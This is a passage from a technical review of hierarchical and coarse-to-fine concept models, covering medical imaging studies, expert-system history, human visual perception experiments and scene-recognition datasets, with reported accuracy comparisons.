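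Cardiac cirrhosis also crosses organ systems. It belongs under "Liver", but in the example by Sticklen and colleagues, its specialist can establish it only after "Heart" has established a leaking valve, and a tree has no link between the two branches. Gomez and Chandrasekaran proposed a shared record in which every specialist could look up the others' conclusions. MDX didn't have one, so its designers copied most of the cirrhosis rules into the branch for portal hypertension, a solution they called ad hoc.

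Infections often affect several organs at once. Pople tested INTERNIST on a patient with leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people can catch from animals. The patient had a fever, signs of liver and kidney involvement and recent contact with small wild animals. Pople expected most experienced doctors to consider leptospirosis from the start, but INTERNIST began with narrower problems that each explained only part of the illness.

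He concluded that there is no single correct hierarchy of diseases and proposed a "tangled" one, in which a disease can have several parents. Viral hepatitis, for example, would be both a liver inflammation and a viral infection. A patient can't have viral hepatitis without both, so its gate should open only if both parents are active. CF-CBM's version for shared attributes opens the gate if any one parent is active. That rule suits a finding such as jaundice, which can result from liver disease or from the destruction of red blood cells, but it is too permissive for viral hepatitis.

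Sometimes a specific finding has to come first because the broad category can't be recognised by itself. Very low blood pressure may indicate one of several types of shock, which doctors define by cause, such as a heart attack for cardiogenic shock or blood loss for hypovolaemic shock. A program that had to establish the type before looking for the cause could never start. In such cases, Sticklen and colleagues would let the parent call its children first and establish itself if one of them succeeds, which resembles HiCEM's upward flow from child to parent.

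## What have hierarchical models shown on medical data?

MDX and INTERNIST used hierarchies that people wrote as rules. In a neural network, a hierarchy can determine which images train each output, how the model combines its outputs, or which concepts feed into others. Two chest X-ray studies, from 2019 and 2020, come closest to testing a gate, because broad findings restrict specific ones in their models and both studies include a flat model of the same size for comparison. Newer concept-based models for pathology, eye disease, ultrasound and dermatology connect their concepts in other ways, even when the papers describe levels, hierarchies or gates.

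### Learning a finding only where its parent is present

In *Deep Hiearchical Multi-Label Classification Applied to Chest X-Ray Abnormality Taxonomies*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2020) gave a network one output for each label in a tree of findings. In the first stage, called conditional training, each output learns only from images in which its parent label is positive. For example, the output for "infiltration" learns only from X-rays that show an opacity, because telling one kind of lung opacity from another only makes sense when an opacity is present. The output therefore learns to distinguish infiltration from other kinds of opacity. It also trains on fewer negative examples, which helps when a finding is rare.

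Each output then estimates a conditional probability, meaning the probability of the finding if its parent is present. To get the overall probability, the model multiplies the outputs down the tree. Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, applied this rule to CheXpert, a public dataset whose tree places pneumonia under consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and consolidation under lung opacity. Suppose the network gives lung opacity a probability of 0.8, consolidation 0.5 if there is an opacity, and pneumonia 0.5 if there is consolidation:

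$$P(\text{pneumonia}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2$$

Consolidation has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A child can never have a higher probability than its parent, so if all labels share one cutoff, no child can be active without its parent. The multiplication is a soft gate. A hard gate with a cutoff of 0.5 would have set pneumonia to zero, because consolidation is below the cutoff.

This multiplication is necessary because the network's pneumonia output wasn't trained to score clear lungs, and might give a clear lung a conditional probability of 0.9. If the probability of an opacity is 0.02 and that of consolidation given an opacity is 0.5, multiplying all three still gives a pneumonia probability of only 0.009.

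Neither chest X-ray model is a CBM, because each outputs its labels as final answers instead of using them to compute a diagnosis. But a CBM could use the findings "infiltration" and "scarring" as concepts, so the results still show whether knowing the parent helps to detect the child.

### A second stage on all images

A network that has learned its specific findings from a restricted set of images still has to work on every patient. In the second stage, Chen and colleagues therefore train it on all images, using the products themselves as its predictions:

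$$\hat{p}_m = \prod_{m' \in A(m)} \hat{z}_{m'}$$

Here $A(m)$ contains label $m$ and all the labels above it, and $\hat{z}$ is a network output. If a finding is present, the loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which splits into a sum. If the finding is absent, the loss depends on 1 minus the product, which doesn't split and can cause numerical errors. Chen and colleagues derived a stable formula for this case. It raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.864 to 0.872 when they skipped the conditional training stage, but only from 0.886 to 0.887 when they included it.

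Pham and colleagues instead freeze all layers except the last, retrain that layer on the full dataset and multiply the outputs only when making predictions. This could count the parents' probabilities twice. If the retraining includes pneumonia's output on images without consolidation, that output will move towards the overall probability of pneumonia, which already takes the parents into account. In the example, the three outputs would become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and their product would be 0.064 instead of 0.2. Such an error would hardly affect ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the images rank.

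*Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) also uses conditional training and the product rule on CheXpert. In dermatology, Barata and colleagues have used taxonomies of skin lesions to diagnose the broad category first and then the specific one.

### How much of the gain comes from the tree

Chen and colleagues trained on PLCO, a collection of about 198,000 chest X-rays from a US cancer-screening trial. Radiologists labelled these images by looking at them, whereas software extracted CheXpert's labels from radiology reports. The tree has 14 specific findings and five broader categories. Chen and colleagues based it on the trial's own divisions and common groupings, but don't claim it is clinically useful.

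All the models in the table use the same type of network. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and it is low here because most of the findings are rare.

| Model | ROC-AUC, specific findings | Average precision | ROC-AUC, abnormal images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 14 specific findings | 0.871 | 0.234 | 0.806 |
| Flat, all 19 labels | 0.867 | 0.221 | 0.808 |
| Multiplication without conditional training | 0.872 | 0.214 | 0.799 |
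| Conditional training only | 0.879 | 0.229 | 0.822 |
| Conditional training, then training on products | 0.887 | 0.250 | 0.832 |

The full method gained 0.020 over the flat model with all 19 labels. The two have the same outputs, so a difference in size can't explain the gain. But the full method had two training stages and the flat model only one, so extra training may explain part of it. Conditional training alone took one stage and still gained 0.012, but it gained only 0.008 over the better flat model and had slightly lower average precision than that model.

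Multiplication without conditional training helped little, and on images with at least one abnormality it was less accurate than the flat models. The full method's lead over the flat model with 19 labels was slightly larger on these images, at 0.024, even though the top of the tree has nothing to filter out in them. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from learning to distinguish sibling findings, and less from the gate suppressing false findings in healthy patients.

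Chen and colleagues also tested their method on PadChest, another chest X-ray dataset, using 121,242 images and a tree of 30 labels. The full method raised the ROC-AUC for specific findings from 0.825 to 0.837, while multiplication and conditional training each reached 0.831 on their own. On abnormal images, the full method raised the score from 0.739 to 0.778.

The gains on CheXpert were similar. Pham and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 X-rays and tested on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled. Because the report-reading software marks many findings as uncertain, they tried five ways of handling those labels, each with and without conditional training. With all five, conditional training raised the average ROC-AUC across five findings, by between 0.009 and 0.020. When they counted uncertain findings as present, for example, the average rose from 0.860 to 0.872.

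Scores for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation, which all have parents in the CheXpert tree, rose in all five pairs. The score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which has no parent, rose in three pairs and fell in two. We would expect this pattern if the tree itself were responsible for the improvement. But the pairs share the same 200 studies, and Pham and colleagues give no margins of error, so chance could still account for some of the improvement.

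### When reports give only the broad finding

A tree may be more useful when the specific labels are incomplete. A radiologist looking at a poor image may report an "opacity" without saying whether it is infiltration or atelectasis. A flat model with outputs only for specific findings can't learn anything about opacities from this report, but a hierarchical model can use it to train its "opacity" output and leave the outputs below it unchanged.

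Chen and colleagues simulated this by deleting labels from 88,737 of the PLCO images. If an image had a positive label for "opacity", "pleural abnormality" or "pulmonary nodules and masses", they deleted all the labels below it with a probability of up to 0.7. They used lower probabilities higher up the tree, since reports are less likely to omit a broad finding. They report that the hierarchical model lost much less accuracy than the flat ones.

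Pham and colleagues point out that, with this approach, each additional level of the tree excludes more images from the first training stage, because an output can learn only from images in which its parent is present. They also note that a hierarchy of diseases is difficult to construct and usually imperfect.

### Morphology concepts that feed biomarkers

*ConceptM3oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pathology model with two levels of concepts but no gate between them. The model sorts children's brain tumours into four classes using scans of stained tissue and graphs of how the cells are arranged. Its main dataset contains 199 slides from 196 patients.

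The first level consists of five morphology concepts, such as necrosis (dead tissue) and mitotic activity (how many cells are dividing). GPT-4 extracted their labels from pathology reports. The second level consists of five biomarkers, such as the H3K27M mutation, which laboratories identify with special stains or molecular tests. To predict a biomarker, the model combines its morphology vectors with its internal representation of the slide:

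$$\text{input to biomarkers} = [\,z;\ c_1;\ \ldots;\ c_5\,]$$

Here $z$ is the representation of the slide and each $c$ is a morphology vector. A tumour without necrosis can still have an H3K27M mutation, so switching off the biomarker when necrosis is absent would be wrong. Morphology is easier to see under a microscope than biomarkers are, but it isn't a broader category of them. The model's gating network only sets how much weight each of four subnetworks gets. Shen and colleagues' network for lung nodules also passes information upwards, from fine features of the nodule to a malignancy score.

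The hierarchical version, which uses all ten concepts, had the highest ROC-AUC but the lowest macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight. Its macro-F1 was 0.747, compared with 0.773 for a flat version with the five morphology concepts and 0.749 for a flat version with the five biomarkers. Its ROC-AUC was 0.761, compared with 0.672 and 0.726 for the same two flat versions. It is unclear from the results table whether the ROC-AUC is for tumour classes or concepts, and 0.672 would be surprisingly low for classes that the model identifies so well.

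This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because each flat version has only half of the ten concepts. A flat version with all ten would show whether predicting morphology first helps. The test sets are also small, with about 20 slides in each round of cross-validation.

The model's answers may depend less on its concepts than its design suggests. A residual pathway carries information from the slide to the answer even when that information matches no concept. When Wang and colleagues replaced the vectors with single concept scores, macro-F1 fell to 0.368.

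Concepts seemed to help when there was little training data. With 50 training slides, macro-F1 was 0.667, compared with 0.564 for PathMoE, a similar model without concepts. This supports using concepts, but it doesn't show that arranging them in a hierarchy helps. With the full 164 training slides, the version with only biomarkers had the highest average score.

### A disease grade that changes how lesions interact

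Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina, and ophthalmologists grade it in five stages according to the lesions they see. *Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a model that first predicts the grade, uses it to help recognise the lesions, and then predicts the grade again from the lesions.

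For each grade $k$, a table $M^{(k)}$ records how often every pair of lesions occurs together in the training images. The model averages these tables, using its first estimate of the grade as weights:

$$M = \sum_k a_k M^{(k)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and haemorrhages occur together in 10% of mild cases and 60% of moderate ones. If the model gives "mild" a probability of 0.25 and "moderate" 0.75, the link between the two lesions has a strength of 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.475. The model then updates each lesion's vector three times, using information from the lesions linked to it, before predicting which lesions are present.

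The coarse grade changes the links between lesions but doesn't switch any lesion off, so it influences the fine concepts softly rather than gating them. As in CF-CBM, the coarse concept is also the answer. If the first estimate of the grade is wrong, the model will use the wrong links to detect the lesions that should determine the final grade.

Xu and colleagues tested this influence by replacing the grade-specific links with links that were the same for all grades. On DDR, a public dataset from which they used 2,334 images, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.941 for grades and from 0.935 to 0.925 for lesions. Without any links, it was 0.936 for grades and 0.922 for lesions, so most of the improvement for lesions came from making the links depend on the grade. This tests coarse-to-fine influence more directly than the pathology comparison because the rest of the model stayed the same. However,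 the drop of 0.006 for grades is close to the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.005 for the full model.

Xu and colleagues also used a form of coarse-to-fine prompting to label lesions in training images that had no lesion labels. They gave each image, with a prompt based on its known grade, to two multimodal language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then combined the language models' descriptions of the lesions with the output of a network that outlines lesions. A model trained on the resulting labels had a ROC-AUC of 0.897 for lesions, compared with 0.935 when trained on human labels.

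In this case, the language models helped to label training images and did not diagnose patients. The prompt may also have affected the labels, because a model told that a case is severe may list lesions typical of severe cases even if they aren't visible in the image. In early trials, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was prone to such hallucinations when it labelled lesions by itself.

### Levels without coarse and fine concepts

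*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous condition in which the placenta grows too deeply into the womb. The model has two levels of hypergraphs, which are networks where one link can connect more than two points. One hypergraph connects related concepts, and the other connects similar parts of an image. The image hypergraph helps the model estimate concept labels for scans that don't have any. Neither hypergraph ranks concepts from broad to specific, and the model has no concept gate.

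Its dataset contains 671 ultrasound scans with 45 concepts and three levels of severity. With all concept labels available, the model classified 79.9% of scans correctly, compared with 75.9% for a standard CBM, 77.8% for a CEM and 78.2% for an ordinary network without concepts. The standard deviations were between 2 and 11 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain.

When only a tenth of the scans had concept labels, adding the hypergraph of concepts raised concept accuracy from 73.6% to 80.4%, but diagnostic accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.4%. Relations between concepts can therefore be useful even if they don't form a hierarchy.

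*Concept-induced Graph Perception Model for Interpretable Diagnosis* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) describes a model with two "scales" of this kind. One measures how important a concept is among its neighbours, and the other how important it is in the whole graph. The concepts are all in a single flat list. On 827 images of moles and melanomas, with the seven criteria of the seven-point checklist as concepts, the model's ROC-AUC for diagnosis was 0.885, compared with 0.819 for a standard CBM. On 254 breast ultrasound images, it was 0.891 compared with 0.754, although the standard CBM classified more images correctly (74.9% compared with 72.8%). Zhao and colleagues don't report results without the graph, so other parts of the model may be responsible for the differences.

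One of their examples also raises doubts about what the concept values mean. Increasing the weight of "atypical pigment network" changed the diagnosis from melanoma to a harmless mole, although the checklist counts this finding towards melanoma. The reversal may occur because the classifier receives a measure of each concept's importance rather than its presence. A dermatologist who raised the value to report an atypical network would get the opposite of the intended effect.

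### A gate without a hierarchy

*SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) uses an explicit gate in a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes. The model's 160 concepts include broad ones, such as "cardiac", and specific ones, such as "fibrillation", but the model doesn't arrange them in a hierarchy. It combines evidence for all the concepts into one vector of 768 numbers, and the gate multiplies each number by a learned value between 0 and 1. Because the gate acts on this combined vector, "cardiac" doesn't control "fibrillation".

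The concept scores that a doctor can inspect come from a separate output that the model doesn't use for diagnosis, so correcting the score for "fever" would not change the diagnosis codes.

Sved and Lu tested SHIFAMIND on 17,088 hospital admissions and 50 common codes. Its macro-F1 was 0.712, compared with 0.711 for the strongest conventional model and 0.164 for a CBM with the same text encoder. The CBM had to predict the codes from 160 single scores, while SHIFAMIND could use the vector, so the gap between them is evidence that a wider channel preserves more information. It doesn't show whether broad concepts should restrict specific ones.

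### What clinicians have tested

Only the two chest X-ray studies compare a model in which parent concepts gate their children with a flat model of equal size. The table also shows what clinicians did in each study beyond labelling images or checking lists of concepts.

| Study | Does a broad finding restrict a specific one? | Does a comparison isolate the hierarchy? | Clinicians' role in testing |
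|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, by multiplication | Largely, but with an extra training stage | None reported |
| Pham and colleagues | Yes, by multiplication | Largely, but on only 200 studies | Competed with the model |
| Wang and colleagues | No, morphology feeds biomarkers | No, the flat versions have fewer concepts | Explained selected diagnoses |
| Xu and colleagues | No, the grade adjusts links between lesions | It isolates the grade's influence | None reported |
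| Yang and colleagues | No | There is no hierarchy of concepts | Checked heat maps |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | There is no hierarchy of concepts | None reported |

Pham and colleagues compared their system with three radiologists on 500 studies, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. The system outperformed an average of 2.6 of the three radiologists across five findings. But it combined six networks, and the comparison didn't include a combination of six flat networks, so it doesn't show how much the hierarchy contributed. Pham and colleagues also tested the radiologists and the system separately, so the results can't show whether a hierarchy helps a radiologist who uses the system.

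An independent neuropathologist explained the diagnosis for one slide from each of the four tumour classes, and Wang and colleagues compared these explanations with the concepts that contributed most to the pathology model's answers. In a high-grade tumour, five of the six concepts matched. The exception was mitotic activity, which the model scored at 0.02 although the pathology report recorded six dividing cells in ten microscope fields. Wang and colleagues chose only slides that the model had classified correctly, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model's concepts would help a pathologist notice a wrong diagnosis.

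Two radiologists examined heat maps from the placenta model and a breast ultrasound version. They agreed that the highlighted areas matched the intended concepts. Their review is evidence about where the model finds a concept, but it didn't test whether a doctor can use the concept to correct an error.

None of these studies had clinicians work with a model that gates one concept on another. A direct test would have doctors read the same cases with gated and ungated versions of one model, including cases where the model missed the broad finding.

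## How does knowing the scene constrain what is found in it?

A spiculated margin requires a mass, but a kettle can appear outside a kitchen, so the argument for using the scene to guide the search for objects has to rest on probability. It also draws on experiments in which people seem to grasp a whole image before its details.

### Large letters made of small ones

In *Forest Before Trees*, Navon (1977) built large letters out of small ones, such as a large H made of small Ss. In one experiment, 14 students saw one of these figures for 40 milliseconds in an unpredictable position, followed by a masking pattern of dots. They reported the large letter for half of the session and the small one for the other half. The table gives their average response times in milliseconds. In the neutral condition, the level they were told to ignore showed a rectangle instead of a letter.

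| Letter to report | Neutral | Same letter at both levels | Different letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 462 | 471 | 477 |
| Small | 573 | 581 | 664 |

The students identified the large letter more than 100 milliseconds sooner. A conflicting large letter delayed their report of the small one by 83 milliseconds, but a conflicting small letter had no significant effect on their report of the large one. In another experiment, students identified spoken letters while they watched the figures, and only the large letters interfered with this task. All but three of the students had failed to notice that the figures consisted of letters.

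Navon argued that seeing the whole first is useful because it narrows down what each part could be. His experiments used large letters made of small ones, and he designed them so that the large letter gives no information about the small ones. The results therefore show which level people process first, but not whether it helps them recognize the second.

He also describes an experiment that comes closer to real objects. Viewers briefly saw a clock with Greek letters in place of the hours and arms in sleeves in place of the hands. They all recognised the clock, but they recognised its details at a rate below chance. Perhaps they reported the details that clocks usually have, in which case recognising the clock made them worse at seeing its parts.

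The advantage of the whole tends to disappear when the figure fills more than 7 to 10 degrees of the visual field, when viewers know where to look, or when they have more time, according to Kimchi's *The perception of hierarchical structure* (2015). Navon's follow-up, *The forest revisited* (1981), reports that the size of the advantage, and even its presence, depends on the visual angle and on where the image falls on the retina.

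The number and size of the parts also affect whether viewers perceive the whole or the parts first. Kimchi showed viewers a pattern for between 40 and 690 milliseconds, then measured whether they were faster to match two new figures that shared its overall shape or two that shared its parts. With many small parts, the overall shape had an effect after brief exposures and the parts only after longer ones. With a few large parts, the order was reversed. Her explanation is that many small elements close together are probably the texture of one object, while a few large ones are probably separate objects. A worktop covered in ingredients might therefore call for identifying the whole first, and a table with two chairs for identifying the parts first.

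### Two scenes in one picture

In *From Blobs to Boundary Edges* (1994), Schyns and Oliva tested the order in which viewers use coarse and fine information. They combined the blurred shapes of one scene, such as a city, with the sharp edges of another, such as a highway. As Brand and Johnson (2014) describe the design in *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures*, viewers saw the composite for 30 or 150 milliseconds, then an ordinary photograph, and judged whether the two matched. After 30 milliseconds they were more accurate when the photograph matched the blurred scene, and after 150 milliseconds when it matched the sharp one.

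Poor visibility of the edges can't explain this, because viewers did well even at 30 milliseconds when they saw the sharp scene by itself. Schyns and Oliva concluded that the blurred layout activates a stored schema of a scene, which fine detail then refines or refutes. Their account differs from a hard gate because fine detail can refute the schema.

Three years later, the same researchers showed in *Coarse blobs or fine edges?* (Oliva and Schyns, 1997) that the order can change. Twenty-four adults first named six composites that had a scene in one layer and noise in the other. The scene was in the blurred layer for half of the adults and in the sharp layer for the rest. They then named 12 composites with a real scene in each layer, without being told of the change. Those who had practised on blurred scenes named the blurred scene 73% of the time, and those who had practised on sharp scenes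 named the sharp one 72% of the time. All but one said they had seen only one scene in each picture.

Viewers' visual systems still registered the scene they didn't notice. In a further experiment, viewers named the blurred scene in a composite and overlooked the sharp one. When the overlooked scene appeared in blurred form 1.2 seconds later, they named it 29 milliseconds faster than otherwise. The unused evidence would therefore still be available if the first interpretation failed, whereas CF-CBM can't recover masked concepts in this way.

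Later studies disagree about which layer people prefer. Brand and Johnson's viewers mostly named the blurred scene at both short and long exposures, although a separate test showed that they were better at detecting the sharp one. Rotshtein, Schofield and colleagues (2010) found that which layer is easier to use depends on the decision. For example, people found it easier to tell faces from houses with fine detail, but to judge a face's gender with coarse information. *Post-Saccadic Disruption of Semantic Category Information in Naturalistic Scenes* found that brain scans contained more information about the scene's category when people viewed sharp images than when they viewed blurred ones. Coarse-to-fine processing therefore seems to be a common strategy that people adapt to the task. A model that always decides the coarse concept first is less flexible than the human vision it is said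 to resemble.

The word "coarse" also has different meanings in these studies and in interpretable models. Oliva and Schyns point out that blur and size are independent, since a large letter can have sharp edges and a small one can be blurred. CF-CBM uses a whole image and 16 patches, which correspond to Navon's large and small letters, and involves no blurring. In a hierarchy of concepts, "coarse" means more general, as "animal" is broader than "dog" even when both describe the same sharp region of a photograph. The experiments on vision offer some support for looking at the whole image before its parts, but they don't show that people recognise "animal" before "dog".

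### Objects in the wrong place

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) tested whether a scene affects the recognition of an object in it. Viewers read the name of an object, saw a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, then saw a marker at one position and had to say whether the named object had been there. In some drawings, the object broke a rule that objects normally obey: it floated without support, let the background show through it, was the wrong size, was in an unusual position or was unlikely to occur in that scene at all, like a fire hydrant in a kitchen.

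Viewers missed an object more often when it broke such a rule, and more often still when it broke several at once. Unlikely objects and wrong sizes were at least as disruptive as a lack of support, even though judging that a hydrant doesn't belong in a kitchen requires some idea of what both of them are. A floating object could look wrong even to someone who didn't recognise it.

The result could mean that the scene helps people see the object, or only that it influences their guesses when they have seen too little. A viewer who reads "kettle", glimpses a kitchen and notices a vague shape at the marker has good reason to answer yes. A statistical model can separate these influences by using one term for how likely the object is in that scene and another for the visual evidence in the patch.

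### Contextual priming

Torralba (2003), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, built such a model. It describes an image in two ways. The local features, $v_L$, describe the patch that may contain the object. The contextual features, $v_C$, summarise the whole image by recording roughly how strong the edges of each orientation and scale are in each part of it. If $O$ stands for the object's presence, Bayes' rule gives

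$$P(O \mid v_L, v_C) = \frac{P(v_L \mid O, v_C)}{P(v_L \mid v_C)}\; P(O \mid v_C)$$

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the object before anyone examines the patch. The fraction measures how much better the patch fits the object than it fits such images in general. Torralba's model learned the prior from images with labelled objects. It also predicted an object's likely position and size from the same contextual features, so a detector could search the most promising regions first.

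Suppose a patch shows a blurred, silvery shape with something like a spout. In this invented example, such a patch is four times as likely if there is a kettle than if there isn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that this ratio is the same in every scene. We can then multiply it by the prior odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{kettle} \mid \text{patch, scene})}{P(\text{no kettle} \mid \text{patch, scene})} = 4 \times \frac{P(\text{kettle} \mid \text{scene})}{P(\text{no kettle} \mid \text{scene})}$$

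In a kitchen, if the prior at this position is 0.4, the odds are 4 × 0.4/0.6 = 2.67, or a probability of 0.73. In a street, where the prior is 0.001, the same calculation gives 0.004. The table also includes a sharp view of a kettle, which we assume is 5,000 times as likely if a kettle is there as if there isn't one.

| Scene | Before examining the patch | Blurred patch | Sharp patch |
|---|---|---|---|
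| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.73 | More than 0.99 |
| Street | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.83 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the model labels the blurred patch a kettle in the kitchen but not in the street, and labels the sharp patch a kettle in both. The scene acts as a soft gate because strong local evidence can overcome it. A hard gate would have set the probability of a kettle in the street to zero for both patches. The soft gate can also raise an object's probability when the scene is favourable.

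The multiplication used in the chest X-ray models caps the child's probability at the parent's. That is correct for pneumonia and lung opacity, because the child implies the parent, but it would not work for objects and scenes. If a model gave "kitchen" a probability of 0.01, multiplication would cap "kettle" at 0.01 even if a kettle filled half the picture. The scene prior has to allow for kettles outside kitchens.

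Uncertainty about the scene carries over to the object in the same way. If the image is equally likely to be a kitchen or a street, the prior probability of a kettle is the average of 0.4 and 0.001, or about 0.2, and the probability that the blurred patch is a kettle is 0.50. A model that first committed to one of the two scenes would give 0.73 or 0.004.

Torralba's contextual features have no names, such as "kitchen", that a person could check. An interpretable version could replace them with a named scene concept that a user could correct. But it would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the model classifies an image as a kitchen mainly because of a shape that resembles a kettle, the kitchen label isn't independent evidence that the shape is a kettle.

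### Naming a scene and parsing it

On scene photographs, CF-CBM, HIL-CBM and HypCBM use concepts as evidence for the name of the scene, which is the reverse of contextual priming. In the SUN397 test, which Uyterlinde and colleagues describe as one of scene understanding, the model only has to choose one of 397 names for each photograph. Places365, which HIL-CBM uses, is also a test of naming scenes.

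A model can name a kitchen correctly while reporting a kettle that isn't there, and neither test would penalise the error. The experiments with composite pictures suggest that naming a scene may require little detail, since people could match a scene from its blurred shapes after 30 milliseconds. Accuracy at naming scenes is therefore weak evidence that a model's fine concepts are correct.

Scene parsing is more demanding because it requires a label for every region of the image. The hierarchy can link a whole to its regions, a room to its contents, or a broad label to a specific one.

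SAM 3, which Carion, Gustafson and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, finds and outlines everything in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Its training data include about four million different phrases. One part of the model estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in the image at all, and the others score the candidate regions on the assumption that it does. The model multiplies the two:

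$$\text{score of region } i = P(\text{present in image}) \times P(\text{region } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{present in image})$$

If the model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.05 for the whole image, it multiplies a region's score of 0.9 by 0.05 to get 0.045. This cap is logically sound because the parent concept is "there is a kettle somewhere in this image" rather than "this is a kitchen", and a region can't contain a kettle unless the image does. But if the model overlooks a small kettle when it judges the whole image, it lowers the scores of all regions, including the one that contains the kettle.

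*Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, the source of HIL-CBM's tree-path loss, segments images from fine to coarse. The network starts with small areas of similar appearance and merges them into larger segments in its later layers. It uses the smaller segments to predict specific labels and the larger ones to predict broad labels. A beak and a wing might help identify the species before they merge into the outline of a bird. The method learns its segments from image labels alone, so nobody has to outline objects by hand. But the segments are a by-product of classification and have no names that a user could check.

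Scene graphs record objects as points and the relations between them as links. Werby, Huang and colleagues (2024) built one for robots, HOV-SG, that divides a building into floors, floors into rooms and rooms into objects. Each room and object has a vector from a vision-language model, so a user can search for it in ordinary words. If someone asks for the mug in the kitchen on the second floor, a language model splits the request into floor, room and object. The system then selects the floor, the best-matching room on it and the best-matching object in that room. The graph took up 75% less space than maps that store such vectors densely.

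This search works like a hard gate. The user asked for a mug in the kitchen, so a mug in any other room can't be the answer. The graph also records where an object is regardless of what is typical of the room, so it lists a kettle in a bedroom under that bedroom. But a mistake about which room is the kitchen would send the robot to the wrong mug, or to none.

### A kitchen in which every onion is labelled

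To test whether a model's fine concepts are right, researchers need to know what each image contains and where. Photographs rarely come with such labels. PseudoKitchens, the dataset of computer-generated kitchens that Hill and colleagues used for Concept Splitting, has them because the software draws each image from data that specify what is in the scene.

The dataset has 10,000 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, each 512 by 512 pixels. For each image, a program selects one of ten recipes and one of five kitchen layouts, then varies the floor, walls, lighting and camera position. It places the recipe's ingredients on worktops and tables, along with irrelevant objects such as saucepans. The model must identify the recipe.

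The recipes use 29 ingredients, 12 of which belong to three groups that serve as coarse concepts:

- Fruit includes bananas, oranges, apples, pears and pineapples.
- Vegetables include onions, carrots, potatoes, peppers and courgettes.
- Pasta includes macaroni and spaghetti.

Every ingredient in a group is a kind of the coarse concept, so a gate is justified.

The 3D software, Blender, also produces a mask for every ingredient that marks which pixels show it. Some ingredients end up behind other objects or outside the picture. A risotto always includes onion, garlic and rice, so a model that recognises a risotto from its other ingredients could predict onion even when none is visible. If the labels listed each recipe's ingredients, this would count as correct. With the masks, researchers can select images where the onion isn't visible and check whether the model still predicts it. They can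 also check whether the model's evidence for "onion" comes from the onion's pixels or from the cheese beside it.

Hill and colleagues provide the masks for such tests, but they measure only how well the models predict concepts and recipes. They also save the full description of every scene, so researchers could render the same kitchen again with only the onion removed, which is hardly possible with photographs. If the score for "onion" stayed high, the model would be relying on context.

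Some fine concepts in the recipes are a stricter test than the handwritten digits, because a model rarely needs to tell an apple from a pear to identify the recipe. Both occur only in fruit salads and smoothies, whose fruit the program picks at random. Carrots, peppers and courgettes are also interchangeable, since they occur only in vegetable pasta and risotto. The recipe labels carry little information about these distinctions, so if Concept Splitting finds them, they probably come from the CLIP backbone. Bananas, onions, potatoes and spaghetti are different, because each is also a fixed ingredient of at least one recipe.

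Small objects in a large scene may be difficult for models that compare the whole image with a word. Hill and colleagues tried to train LF-CBM on PseudoKitchens using the correct ingredient names, but report no results because the attempt failed.

The dataset can't test the kettle example because every image shows a kitchen, leaving no other scene for comparison. Its kitchens also lack much of the structure that contextual priming depends on. The program chooses a surface at random, favouring larger ones, and drops the ingredient there at a random angle. A model could learn that food lies on worktops and tables, but not that milk is usually in the fridge or that garlic tends to be near the onions. A dataset to test the influence of scenes would need the same exact labels in several types of room, with some objects where people expect them and others where they don't.

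## Does the hierarchy cost accuracy?

Researchers mostly judge hierarchical models by how often the final answer is right, even when a dataset would let them check each concept. Whether a hierarchy lowers that score depends on the model it is compared with. People who already use a flat concept model can compare the two to see what accuracy they would gain or lose by switching. A comparison with the same backbone without concepts measures how much accuracy is lost by using concepts at all. Comparing against a flat model with equally many concepts comes closest to isolating the effect of the hierarchy, because extra concepts can raise accuracy by themselves.

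Five of the models were tested on the same 200 bird species, and the table gives their accuracy in per cent. Their backbones differ, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Accuracy | Flat concept model | Flat model with as many concepts | Backbone without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-CBM, fine level | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.6 | 81.9 |
| HIL-CBM, fine level | 75.4 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
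| HypCBM | 45.3 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 58.7 |
| HiCEM | 74 | 76 | 79 | 80 |
| Deep-HiCEM | 73 | 76 | Not tested | 80 |

HypCBM's flat baseline uses the same concept list as HypCBM, so its result appears in both columns. For CF-CBM, the first flat model compares the whole photograph with the class names, and the second compares patches with the attributes CF-CBM uses. All five models are less accurate than their backbones, but they are more accurate than flat models in some comparisons and less accurate in others.

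### What the link adds in CF-CBM

Panousis and colleagues trained CF-CBM's two levels both separately and linked, using the same CLIP backbone throughout:

| Model | Birds | Scenes (SUN) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no concepts | 81.9 | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Whole image, class names only | 78.9 | 64.6 | 76.6 |
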